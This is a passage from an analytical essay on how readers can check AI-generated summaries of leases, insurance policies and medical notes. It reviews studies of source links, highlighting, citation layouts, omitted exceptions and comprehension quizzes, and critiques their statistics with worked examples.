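A side-by-side view displays the whole document next to the summary, but the reader still has to find the matching clause. A green underline beneath "the tenant may terminate this agreement" would mislead fewer people if they could see the rest of the clause on the same screen. Highlighting marks certain words in either text, usually because they seem important. A phrase-level link connects a phrase in the summary to the passage behind it, so that pointing at "two months' notice" lights up the notice clause. Developers often combine these features, as in TermSight's linked columns, which makes it easy to credit one feature with the effect of another.

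### Linking each phrase to its source

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested phrase-level links on summaries of medical notes. They had GPT-4 write each summary, split it into small claims and match the claims to passages in the note. The summary and the note appeared side by side. When a reader pointed at a claim or a passage, its match in the other text changed colour. A claim with no matching passage stayed unmarked, which could warn the reader that the model had made it up.

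Twenty-one people took part by video call, and the results cover the 20 who finished. Most belonged to a patient and family advisory council, and the median age was 60. A typical note had about 300 words and its summary about 150. Each person answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, then four about notes whose summaries physicians had checked. They had links for half of the questions in each set.

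Some of the errors contradicted the note. One summary in the paper has the doctor requesting more blood pressure tests, while the note lists the patient's blood pressure as stable. Other errors were extrapolations, which the note didn't support but which could still be true. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the person chose all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Someone guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

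| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, verified summary | 75% | 90% |
| Minutes per question, summary with errors | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Minutes per question, all summaries | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The improvement with verified summaries could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the improvement with faulty summaries is far too large to be. Errors in the summary seem to have lowered scores by 62.5 points without links and by 20 points with them, although the two sets used different questions.

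People without links still had the note. Kambhamettu and colleagues don't say how they arranged the note and summary for this group, so it may not have been a true side-by-side view. A 300-word note takes little more than a minute to read, and people spent almost three minutes on each question, but they still got seven in eight wrong. If both texts were on the screen, that alone did little to help. No group had only the summary, so the study can't show whether having the note helped at all.

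The links did not significantly affect how confident people were in their answers. Those who got 12.5% right felt about as sure as those who got 70% right, so people without links had little reason to look again.

The links probably help less in ordinary reading than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote questions that people could answer only by noticing where the summary and the note disagreed. These questions directed people to the faulty part, whereas a tenant reading a lease summary would have no questions to guide them. The result also comes from only four faulty summaries, and the statistical test treats the 40 answers behind each percentage as independent, although each person gave two of them.

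Someone could also follow a link and answer correctly from the note without noticing that the summary was wrong. That person may go on thinking that the summaries are reliable, and may not follow the link next time.

Participants then spent a few minutes reading one of their own medical notes with links. Six started with the summary and used the links to look up details, and five started with the note and used the links to understand it. Only two used the links mainly to check whether the summary was true. One person found an error in the note itself, which comparing a summary with its source is not designed to catch.

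### How accurate the links are

Physicians checked 159 of the links that GPT-4 made for ten notes. They judged 129 fully correct (81%) and 12 incorrect (8%). The other 18 (11%) connected phrases that differed slightly in meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" and "rhinopharyngitis", an infection that often but not always causes both.

Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary. These links can still help, because a reader who sees that the highlighted passage doesn't match the phrase has found the error. A link to only part of the relevant text is more dangerous because it can make a misleading statement look fully supported, as with the half-quoted termination clause.

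Having an expert correct the links is expensive. The physicians spent 10 to 25 minutes on each summary and note and were paid $60 an hour. At the same rate per word, a 40-page lease with 300 words per page would take about 7 to 17 hours and cost $400 to $1,000. Almost any tool for tenants will therefore have to use links that nobody has checked.

Developers also have to decide how much text each link should highlight. A single sentence gives the reader the least to read, but models seem to choose single sentences badly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long documents divided into numbered blocks. The models answered questions and cited the blocks that supported each statement. The researchers varied block length from 1 to 32 sentences and compared statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

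They scored the citations for each statement with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of cited blocks that are relevant to the statement, and R is 1 if the blocks together fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. An AI judge made these decisions and agreed exactly with human annotators 81% of the time.

When Llama 3.3 70B cited four to seven sentences in total, it scored 0.507 with one-sentence blocks and 0.687 with four-sentence blocks. When it cited 8 to 15 sentences, it scored 0.372 with one-sentence blocks and 0.667 with eight-sentence blocks. The best block length was usually four or eight sentences, and it was longer than the shortest available in all 16 combinations of model and amount of text. Answers were about equally accurate at every block length, so the models mostly had the right answer and cited the wrong evidence for it.

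Wang and colleagues suggest that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. A lease might say, "The tenant may end the agreement early. This requires two months' notice." A reader needs both sentences to know that ending the agreement early requires two months' notice, and a longer block keeps them together. Some of the improvement may also come from the scoring, because a longer block is more likely to contain something relevant. The study didn't involve readers. Longer blocks would give them more to read, but a paragraph is still very short compared with a lease.

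### Showing evidence against a claim

A reader who follows a link to the best supporting passage can miss a passage elsewhere that contradicts the claim. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for AI answers to scientific questions that looks for both kinds of passage. A reader clicks on a sentence in the answer to see its separate claims, then chooses a claim to see excerpts from all the papers cited in the answer, labelled as supporting or contradicting it. Clicking on an excerpt opens the paper at that passage. If the excerpt cites another study, the reader can often open an excerpt from that study too.

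Fifteen students, most of them doctoral or medical students, spent ten minutes examining one claim with this tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that had the cited papers loaded. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which system they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. For factual correctness, the averages were 4.13 and 3.07. The median student opened excerpts in the papers 20 times with the tool and opened two papers with the chatbot. One student said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement".

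These students had to revise a claim, so they had a reason to look for evidence against it. The experiment didn't include planted errors or measure whether anyone rejected a false claim. When another researcher checked the tool's labels on the 113 excerpts, all the "contradicting" labels were correct, but only 73.5% of the "supporting" ones were. Most of the excerpts wrongly labeled "supporting" were on the right subject but gave no specific evidence for the claim. Kambhamettu and colleagues leave open whether readers would notice these errors.

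Other recent work offers more ideas than evidence. In *TreeReader*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) linked each point in summaries of scientific papers to its source text, but only five people tried the system. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes that tools help readers see how a source supports a claim, as well as whether it does. For a lease, that might mean distinguishing a notice period stated in the clause from one the model inferred.

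### Highlights that make wrong answers look right

Matching colours across two texts does not always help people find errors. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the important facts in a question and used the same colours where those facts appeared in the answer. Sixty-three students then checked ten answers each, some to arithmetic problems and some to questions about a passage. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the answers with or without the colours and gave them two minutes per answer.

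| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Error detection rate | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Discrimination | 51.0 points | 39.3 points |

Students with highlights worked faster and accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. At these rates, highlights would increase the share of right decisions if more than about 75% of the answers were correct, but students would accept 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights.

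In *Traceable Text*, by contrast, linking the summary to its source helped people most when the summary was wrong. This is probably because GPT-4's errors were in the linked phrases, and the links led to passages that didn't support them. But a model solving an arithmetic problem can copy every number correctly and then make a mistake in the calculation. The highlights show only that the numbers were copied correctly, but the reader may take this as confirmation of the answer.

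A lease summary could have the same problem. Suppose it says, "The rent is $1,000 and the service charge is $150, so you pay $1,250 a month." The first two figures match the lease, and links or colours would correctly connect them to it. The total is $100 too high, and no clause contains it.

### Bold type and dependency on AI

Highlighting can also mark important words without connecting them to the source. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of highlighting with 338 students, nearly all in business or economics. Each student saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. Some versions were accurate, and others had critical medical details changed in three places. The researchers put key parts of the AI version in bold for some students. Students then rated their trust from 1 to 5 on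 statements such as "The GenAI's output is accurate."

Bold type had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.704 in the preprint by Ahmed and colleagues). A second experiment with 563 paid online workers was a stronger test, because the wrong versions had six changes and bold type marked all six. The estimated effect on trust was 0.013 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.101, so any average effect was small.

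But good highlighting might not change average trust, because it should make people trust accurate versions more and inaccurate ones less, and the two changes could cancel out. The published results don't include an estimate of whether bold type widened this gap in trust for readers in general. They show only that bold type made no significant difference to how much the gap depended on people's reliance on AI.

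Ahmed and colleagues measured this reliance, which they call learned dependency, before the task. In the first experiment, six statements about habitually using AI to find information and make decisions gave each student a score from 1 to 5. The regression gives the difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate versions as

gap = 2.107 − 0.399 × D,

where D is the dependency score.

| Dependency score | Gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate versions |
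|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 points |
| 2 | 1.31 points |
| 3 | 0.91 points |
| 4 | 0.51 points |
| 5 | 0.11 points |

These values assume that D is the raw score, although according to the paper the researchers first subtracted the average score. If they did, 2.107 would be the gap for a student with average dependency, but its 95% interval, 1.34 to 2.88, is far too wide for an average gap based on 338 people and a five-point scale. An interval that wide fits raw scores, for which 2.107 is the gap extrapolated to a score of zero, which nobody could have.

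In the second experiment, the intervals do fit scores with the average subtracted. The gap was 0.203 points for someone with average dependency and shrank by 0.459 for each additional point of dependency, so it disappeared at about 0.44 points above the average. The smaller gap is surprising, since the inaccurate versions had twice as many errors. One reason may be that two of the four trust statements were about AI tools in general, such as "I trust AI tools", and an error in one set of instructions need not change anyone's opinion of AI tools. The workers were also paid only $0.50 and may have read less carefully than the students.

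Ahmed and colleagues interpret the results to mean that people who depend more on AI may check its output less. But they measured dependency with a questionnaire and couldn't assign it at random, so people with high scores may have differed in other ways, such as reading ability or interest in the task. In the first experiment, the trust and dependency scores were also so closely related (a correlation of about 0.70) that the questionnaires may partly have measured the same attitude. The experiments suggest that the people who use AI most may be the least protected by having the document next to the summary, but they don't show that using AI makes people worse at noticing errors.

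### Where to put the sources

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) varied where on the screen people saw each source's title, website and a short extract. The 372 participants used a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four layouts. The first had a collapsible list behind a button, and the second had a card that appeared when the reader pointed at a citation. The third put all the cards in a footer below each answer, and the fourth put each card in a sidebar next to the sentence that cited it. In all four, clicking a citation or card opened the source.

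| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times pointing at a source card | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Reading sessions with sources | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Sources cited in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People clicked to read a source less than once per round of conversation in every layout, although the chatbot gave each person about 26 citations in total. People pointed the mouse at sources far more often in the footer and sidebar, but the cards there were always visible, and some people may have moved the mouse across them without reading. The collapsible list hid the sources most and led to the most clicks to read them, possibly because the other layouts let people read the short extract without opening anything.

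Layout had no significant effect on trust, confidence or how transparent people found the chatbot. He and Liu take this to mean that designers could make sources more prominent without losing users' trust. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether that trust was justified.

GPT-5.1 scored the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources and used facts. The sidebar's advantage over the collapsible list in the overall score was about

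−0.36 + 0.02 × N,

where N is the number of citations in the chatbot's answers. The sidebar did worse when there were few citations and better when there were many, with the two layouts level at about 18. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere from 14 to 24. He and Liu suggest that a sidebar takes attention away from the text when there are few sources, but helps people keep track of them when there are many. The record of people's actions gives this some support. Sidebar users went from writing back to looking at sources 52% of the time, compared with 32% for users of the collapsible list.

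The number of citations wasn't randomly assigned, however. People who asked more questions generally got more, and they may also have been more interested in the task. A high score also doesn't mean the essay was accurate, because an essay that combined several of the chatbot's false claims into a careful argument could still score well.

The rules of the task probably affected behaviour more than the layout did. Participants had to complete at least four rounds of conversation and cite at least four sources. About 61% stopped after the fourth round, and participants cited between five and six sources on average with every layout. Someone who only wants an answer has no quota and may ignore a sidebar.

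### Using a summary and judging one

In the CSIRO experiment, people with the full article caught about three quarters of the wrong answers. In *Traceable Text*, people without links answered only 12.5% of questions correctly, even though their document was much shorter. The strict scoring in *Traceable Text* explains some of the difference, but the tasks were also different. CSIRO's participants had to decide whether an AI's answer was right, so they were looking for a mismatch. Participants in *Traceable Text* had a question about a patient and a summary of medical notes that seemed to answer it, so many may not have read past the summary.

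A tenant is usually in the second situation. They want to know when to give notice, and the summary has a date. Phrase-level links may help most here, because people can follow a link for more detail and find an error they weren't looking for. In a side-by-side view with no links, readers would have to suspect something first or be patient enough to compare the texts anyway.

The studies' different measures also explain why highlighting seems harmful in one and harmless in the other. Nguyen and colleagues counted decisions about right and wrong answers, so they could see that people accepted more of both with highlighting. Ahmed and colleagues measured trust, which can be the same whether or not a patient notices a wrong dose.

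Researchers could separate the effects of side-by-side views, highlighting and links by giving people the same faulty summaries in four versions: alone, next to the document, next to the document with important words in bold, and next to the document with phrase-level links. Some people should use the summary to answer questions, and others should judge whether each statement is correct.

For a lease, phrase-level links could greatly reduce the cost of checking. *Traceable Text* had about 16 links per 150-word summary, so a one-page, 450-word lease summary might have 48. If each took ten seconds to check, the tenant could follow them all in eight minutes, which costs $4 at the earlier rate of $30 an hour. In the earlier example with two points worth $1,000 and eight worth $50, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, errors would cost the tenant $48 on average. Following every link would be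 worthwhile if it revealed errors that account for more than one twelfth of that loss. But only three of the people who read their own medical notes followed every link.

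## Errors that a cited passage does not reveal

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot to summarise an insurance policy. The summary says "The policy covers water damage" and cites a clause on page 6: "We insure your home against loss or damage caused by water." The quotation is exact and supports the statement. But page 19 excludes loss caused by flood, surface water or the overflow of a river. A homeowner who lives by a river and checks the statement only against the cited clause will accept it and wrongly believe they are insured if the river floods their home.

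A later clause in a contract can take back what an earlier one granted. A cited passage can show that an insurance policy covers water damage, but however carefully readers study that passage, they need the rest of the policy to know that nothing limits the cover.

The homeowner could at least have asked whether the statement about water had exceptions, but some omissions don't relate to any statement in the summary. If the policy requires the owner to report a loss within 48 hours and the summary doesn't mention deadlines, there is no citation to open. Although physicians know what a medical note should contain, they missed most planted omissions when they reviewed notes without the source. Most homeowners know much less about what belongs in an insurance policy.

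### How a search can miss the exclusion

A search for passages that match the statement may not find the exclusion. Suppose the policy has 200 paragraphs, of which 12 contain "water" and 60 contain "damage". With the BM25 formula from earlier, "water" has a weight of 2.78 and "damage" a weight of 1.20. If each word appears once and the paragraphs are of average length, the clause on page 6 scores 3.98 for these two words. The exclusion uses "loss" instead of "damage", so it scores 2.78. If two other paragraphs contain both words, perhaps one on drying out the house and one on making a claim, the three best matches won't include the exclusion.

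A search based on meaning would probably connect floods with water damage more easily. But it would still rank passages by how similar they are to the statement, and a very similar passage can leave the answer unchanged. As with the synthesised answers in the CSIRO experiment, the reader needs several parts of the document at once.

### When readers have the right policy text

Finding the right passage is not enough if readers misunderstand it. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand home insurance clauses in *Read But Not Understood?*. They surveyed 2,500 Americans who had helped choose or renew a home insurance policy, and analysed the answers of 2,440. Participants read about losses such as a collapsed deck and judged on a five-point scale whether a typical policy would cover them. The researchers also showed 1,466 randomly chosen participants the relevant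 text from the most common US policy template. The other 974 relied on what they already knew.

The researchers chose four excerpts totaling 756 words, each containing everything needed to answer the question. The table gives the estimated share of people who answered correctly, whether they chose "probably" or "definitely".

| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Without policy text | With policy text | Difference |
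|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages the house | No | 39.2% | 72.4% | +33.2 points |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62.2% | 37.0% | −25.2 points |
| Customer of a home business slips and sues | No | 48.3% | 63.7% | +15.4 points |
| Friend slips at a small gathering and sues | Yes | 51.7% | 65.7% | +14.0 points |
| Hidden termites make a deck collapse | No | 39.1% | 20.1% | −19.0 points |
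| Deck collapses after the owner ignores termite warnings | No | 58.9% | 59.7% | +0.8 points |
| Faulty switch that the owner had stopped using starts a fire | Yes | 53.1% | 20.6% | −32.5 points |

The policy text helped in three cases, hurt in three and made no real difference in one. The simple average across the seven cases was 50.4% without the text and 48.5% with it. People did no better overall with the text, even though it was short, relevant and complete. A different choice of losses would give a different average, so this doesn't mean that policy text is useless in general.

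The two earthquake cases are the most informative because people read the same excerpt for both, so its length and vocabulary can't explain why it affected accuracy differently. The excerpt begins by excluding loss caused by earth movement, and its last line restores cover for direct loss by fire. It raised accuracy by 33 points in the case where the opening gave the right answer, but lowered it by 25 points in the case where the last line reversed that answer.

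Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that people read until they found what looked like an answer, then stopped or paid less attention. The excerpt about the faulty switch fits this explanation. It excludes loss from "neglect", then defines neglect as failing to protect property during or after a loss. Someone who stopped at "neglect" would probably think of an owner who hadn't repaired a sparking switch. The researchers call this explanation speculative, since the survey doesn't show whether people stopped reading or read to the end and misunderstood.

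Fatigue probably isn't the main reason, because the results were similar when the researchers looked only at the first loss each person judged. That check can't cover the faulty switch, which everyone judged last. People with more insurance experience or higher incomes didn't understand the text significantly better.

The paper's abstract emphasises policies that grant broad cover and then restrict it, as in the water damage example. Of the three cases where the text hurt, only the first deck collapse follows that pattern. In the other two, later text restored cover or narrowed an exclusion. Both mistakes can be expensive, because people may not buy other insurance if they wrongly think a loss is covered, or may never claim for one that is.

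The researchers were also wrong about the deck clause at first. They classified the collapse from hidden termites as covered because the policy covers some collapses caused by hidden insect damage. OpenAI's o3 and other AI models pointed out a later condition that excludes a deck unless its loss results directly from the collapse of a building. The researchers agreed and changed the answer.

### What this means for cited passages

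Schwarcz and colleagues didn't test AI summaries. Their participants had to work out an answer from the policy, whereas a reader of a summary has a statement to compare with the text. That could be easier, because the reader knows what to look for. For example, someone checking the statement "The policy covers fires that start after an earthquake" might keep reading until they reach the line about fire.

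But people who check the summary against the cited passage could also misjudge it. They could reject the correct statement about fire because the passage opens with an exclusion, or accept a false statement that the policy covers the collapsed deck. The passage would cause underreliance in the first case and fail to prevent overreliance in the second.

The text also made people more confident in six of the seven cases. For the deck with hidden termites, the share who were very or extremely confident rose from 32% to 57%, while the share who were right fell from 39% to 20%. Among people who had the text, the confident ones were more accurate than the rest in every case except this one. People who feel sure after reading the clause have less reason to look for another.

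People overestimated their understanding of contracts long before AI summaries existed. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which about 70% of tenants thought most of their lease terms were fairly easy to understand, but only about half could answer simple questions about particular terms.

Tools that show contract text to the public should probably put an exception beside the rule it changes and mark the words that decide the question. They could also add an example, such as "You are covered if a burst pipe floods the kitchen, but not if the river does." In the British experiments on contract terms, worked examples raised scores on the clauses they explained. If a tool shows only the clause, people still have to do the part of the task that Schwarcz's participants found hard.

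### Dropped limits in scientific summaries

AI summaries can also leave out limits that the original states clearly. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (*Royal Society Open Science*), Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

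The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or limit ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result that the study reported in the past tense, or recommended an action. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug effective and safe for such patients.

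The next table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. In the accuracy prompt, the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
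| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models' conclusions broader and nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study, although it seemed to have the opposite effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. A lower temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, was associated with 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion, but most people can't change this setting in an ordinary chatbot.

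The researchers also compared some of the models with experts who summarised the same medical articles for other doctors. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference, because odds aren't probabilities. If 30% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice as many.

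Tense strongly affects these results. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equaled the number that changed the past tense to the present, whichever prompt the researchers used. Unqualified claims about whole categories are also in the present tense by definition, so the measure can't easily separate a harmless change of tense from a serious loss of detail. Few patients would decide differently because surgery "is associated" rather than "was associated" with less cancer, but leaving out the dose and length of the dulaglutide trial matters more.

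Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether other evidence justified the broader claims. They tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

A cited passage would reveal the omission in the dulaglutide example, because the limits are in the same sentence as the result. It won't reveal a limit that appears in another section, as with the flood exclusion. Developers could measure how often each case occurs by checking whether the missing limit falls inside the passage their tool would cite.

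### Product reviews that become more positive

A shift of emphasis can also affect whether people say they would buy a product. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

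For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the paper behind the announcement, the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had each wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive, as they explain in their published replies to peer reviewers. People who read these summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more than people who read the original reviews. The experiment therefore shows that a large change in tone can affect decisions, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary summary. Because it didn't include faithful summaries for comparison, some of the difference may also come from the summaries being shorter than the reviews.

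The researchers tested how often summaries change the tone of the original, using six models: Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most were small, and none was a leading model when the paper appeared in December 2025. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

That figure combines product reviews with news interviews. The published results for each model average 22.4% for reviews and 30.5% for interviews. At least for the first four models tested, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of those models' review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, the kind of change seen in the purchase experiment. If those summaries made people 32 percentage points more likely to buy and nothing else changed, the overall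 purchase rate would rise by about 1.3 percentage points. The summaries that made positive reviews sound neutral would probably reduce purchases.

Some of the apparent changes in tone may be labelling mistakes. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If it got 8% of labels wrong and the mistakes were independent, at least one of the two labels for a review and its summary would be wrong 15.4% of the time. That is close to the measured rate for three of the models, which changed the tone in 14.5% to 16.0% of cases. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a review with mixed opinions will often have a summary with mixed opinions. Some of the changes are therefore likely to be real. The study also had no human summaries for comparison, as one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out.

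A cited passage may not help readers notice that a summary has changed a document's tone. A summary of a tablet review could accurately quote the reviewer's praise for the apps and the screen, even if the reviewer ended by returning the tablet. To notice the change, readers would need to know how much of the review was praise and how it ended.

### What the 60% hallucination rate measures

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* also reports that models hallucinated on 60.33% of questions about recent news, in a separate test that didn't involve summaries or product reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* put this figure in its headline next to the purchase result, which could give the impression that 60% of the summaries contained made-up information.

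In that test, models judged whether short descriptions of political news were true or false. The researchers collected 2,801 real descriptions from after the models' training data ended and paired each with a version that stated the opposite. The models had no article to consult, so they often couldn't have known the answer.

The figure seems to be an average of how often three small models failed to recognise true news. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports failure rates of 25% for Llama 3 8B, 65% for Llama 3.2 3B and 91% for Phi-3-mini, which average 60.33%. Phi-3-mini called almost everything false, including 98% of the false descriptions. These results are a good reason not to ask a small model about events it has no information about, but they don't indicate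 how often a model will invent something when given the document.

### Summarising every part of the document

A developer could try to prevent omissions by making the model cover the whole document. Alessa and colleagues tested a method that splits a text into a beginning, a middle and an end, summarises each separately with about a third of the available words, and joins the results. With Llama 3 8B and product reviews, the average similarity between the summaries and the three parts rose from 0.843 to 0.910. But the share of summaries that strongly favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

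Equal space isn't necessarily a good goal for summarising a contract, because half a sentence about floods may deserve as much space as ten pages of definitions. Splitting the policy could even make the original problem worse, since a model that summarises page 6 without seeing page 19 can't account for the exclusion. Joining the summaries of the parts won't connect the two pages unless another step compares them.

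### Marking what the summary leaves out

A tool could leave the summary unchanged and mark the parts of the document that the summary doesn't cover. It would match every statement in the summary to its source, as it would to create phrase-level links, and highlight the document text that has no match. This would at least give the reader a way to find the 48-hour deadline.

But a short summary leaves out most of a long document. Suppose the policy has 200 paragraphs of 60 words, and the summary has 20 statements, each drawing on two paragraphs that no other statement uses. The tool would highlight the other 160 paragraphs, or 9,600 words. At 265 words a minute, reading them would take about 36 minutes, compared with 45 for the whole policy.

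To save more time, the tool has to pick out the omissions that matter. It could start with sentences that contain deadlines, sums of money, or words such as "unless" and "except". A language model could also rank the sentences, but it might misjudge their importance in the same way as the model that wrote the summary. The reader could help by telling the tool that the house is near a river.

Matching whole paragraphs would also hide some omissions. If one paragraph of the policy excludes both subsidence and flood, and the summary mentions only subsidence, the tool would treat the whole paragraph as summarized. Matching individual sentences or list items would avoid this but produce more highlights.

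### Searching for exceptions to each statement

A more direct remedy for the water damage example is to have a model search the policy for exclusions, conditions and definitions that would make "The policy covers water damage" false in some cases. The model would also need to follow cross-references, because a word like "neglect" may be defined elsewhere. The tool would then show the reader the clause from page 6 and the exclusion from page 19 together.

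With the deck clause, AI models found a condition that insurance experts had missed, which is some reason for optimism. But that was one case, and the models had a short excerpt instead of a full policy. The "contradicting" labels in Attribution Gradients were reliable, but that doesn't show how many contradictions the tool missed, which matters more for exceptions.

An imperfect search for missing exceptions could still be useful. Suppose a summary contains 100 statements, and 10 of them omit an important exception. The search flags 8 of those 10, but also wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. The reader now has 26 warnings to examine, of which 8 are real. Of the 74 statements without a warning, 2 lack an exception, so the risk for those statements has fallen from 10% to 2.7%. However, the reader has to recognise which warnings are real, and Schwarcz's results suggest that this can be difficult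 even with all the relevant text on the screen.

The tool should therefore explain what each exception changes, and the summary should include that exception, as in "The policy covers leaks and burst pipes, but not floods." If the search finds none, the message "No exceptions" could mislead a homeowner, because the program may have missed the relevant passage, as with PRISMe's revised chat. "The search found no exceptions, but it may have missed some" would give a homeowner by a river a reason to look through the exclusions before relying on the policy.

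## Comprehension quizzes before acceptance

A comprehension quiz here means a short set of questions about the content that a reader must answer before going on, for example before signing. The homeowner could read every clause the summary cites and never learn about the 48-hour deadline, because the summary omits it. If the homeowner had to answer "How soon must you report a loss?" before accepting the summary, they would find no answer there and might look in the policy. A quiz also reaches people who never open a source link. But whether it exposes a mistake depends on where its answers come from and which clauses it covers.

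### Where the answer key comes from

Suppose a lease requires three months' notice and the AI summary says two. A quiz asks the tenant how much notice they must give. The table shows how two readers would score, depending on whether the quiz's answer key is based on the summary or the lease.

| | Key from the summary (two months) | Key from the lease (three months) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who believed the summary and answers "two" | Right | Wrong |
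| Reader who checked the lease and answers "three" | Wrong | Right |

If the answer key comes from the summary, a tenant who believes the summary's error is marked correct. A more careful tenant who read the lease fails and then sees "two months" given as the correct answer, which might make them doubt what they read. A chatbot can turn its own summary into a quiz like this in seconds.

Such a quiz can teach a tenant more about the lease and still make the summary's error more likely to harm them. Suppose the summary makes ten points, one of them false, and the quiz raises the number the tenant remembers from six to nine. If every point is equally memorable, the tenant will remember 8.1 true points on average instead of 5.4, but the chance that they remember the false one also rises, from 60% to 90%. The tenant is no better at detecting the error and is now more likely to give notice a month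 late.

If the answer key comes from the lease, the tenant who believed the summary gets the question wrong and has a reason to look again. But if the quiz only displays "Incorrect, try again", the tenant may go back to the summary, find "two months" there, and click on other answers until one works. Displaying the notice clause instead lets the tenant see that the summary is wrong.

A correct answer key based on the lease also makes the quiz partly redundant as an error check, because the developer can compare the summary with the key and correct the notice period before anyone reads the summary. The quiz is more useful for finding errors when its writer doesn't control the summary. For example, a tenants' organisation could publish questions about a standard lease, and tenants could use them to check what their own chatbots had told them.

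### How many errors a short quiz can reach

A quiz can expose an error only if one of its questions concerns the clause that the summary got wrong. Suppose the lease has n clauses, the summary is wrong about m of them, and the quiz has k questions, each on a different clause chosen at random. The chance that at least one question touches an error is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clauses from n. The top of the fraction counts the quizzes that avoid every wrong clause, and the bottom counts all possible quizzes. For a lease with 40 clauses:

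| Number of questions | One wrong clause | Two wrong clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 44.2% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 75.6% |

A five-question quiz would miss a single error seven times out of eight, and a twenty-question quiz would still miss it half the time. A tenant willing to answer twenty questions could probably read much of the lease instead.

These figures are also upper limits on how many errors readers would catch. A question about the notice clause might ask only whether notice must be in writing, which the summary could have right even if it misstates something else in the clause. Readers who see the clause also have to notice that it conflicts with the summary. People given relevant passages in the CSIRO experiment caught about 81% of wrong answers. At that rate, a tenant who takes a five-question quiz on a summary with one misstated clause would catch the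 error about 10% of the time. Feedback that marks an answer wrong might raise the 81%, but it can't increase the 12.5% chance that the quiz covers the misstated clause.

A quiz is more useful when it asks about the clauses where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose eight of the 40 clauses are important and all five questions come from those eight. If the summary is wrong about one of the eight, the chance that a question covers that clause rises from 12.5% to 62.5%, but the quiz will miss an error anywhere else. When errors are equally likely in every clause, the overall chance of covering an error is still 12.5%, so the benefit is that the quiz covers more serious errors, not more of them.

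In the earlier example of a summary with two $1,000 points and eight $50 points, errors would cost the tenant $48 on average. If two quiz questions tested random points, those points would account for an average of $9.60 of that, compared with $40 if the questions tested the two $1,000 points.

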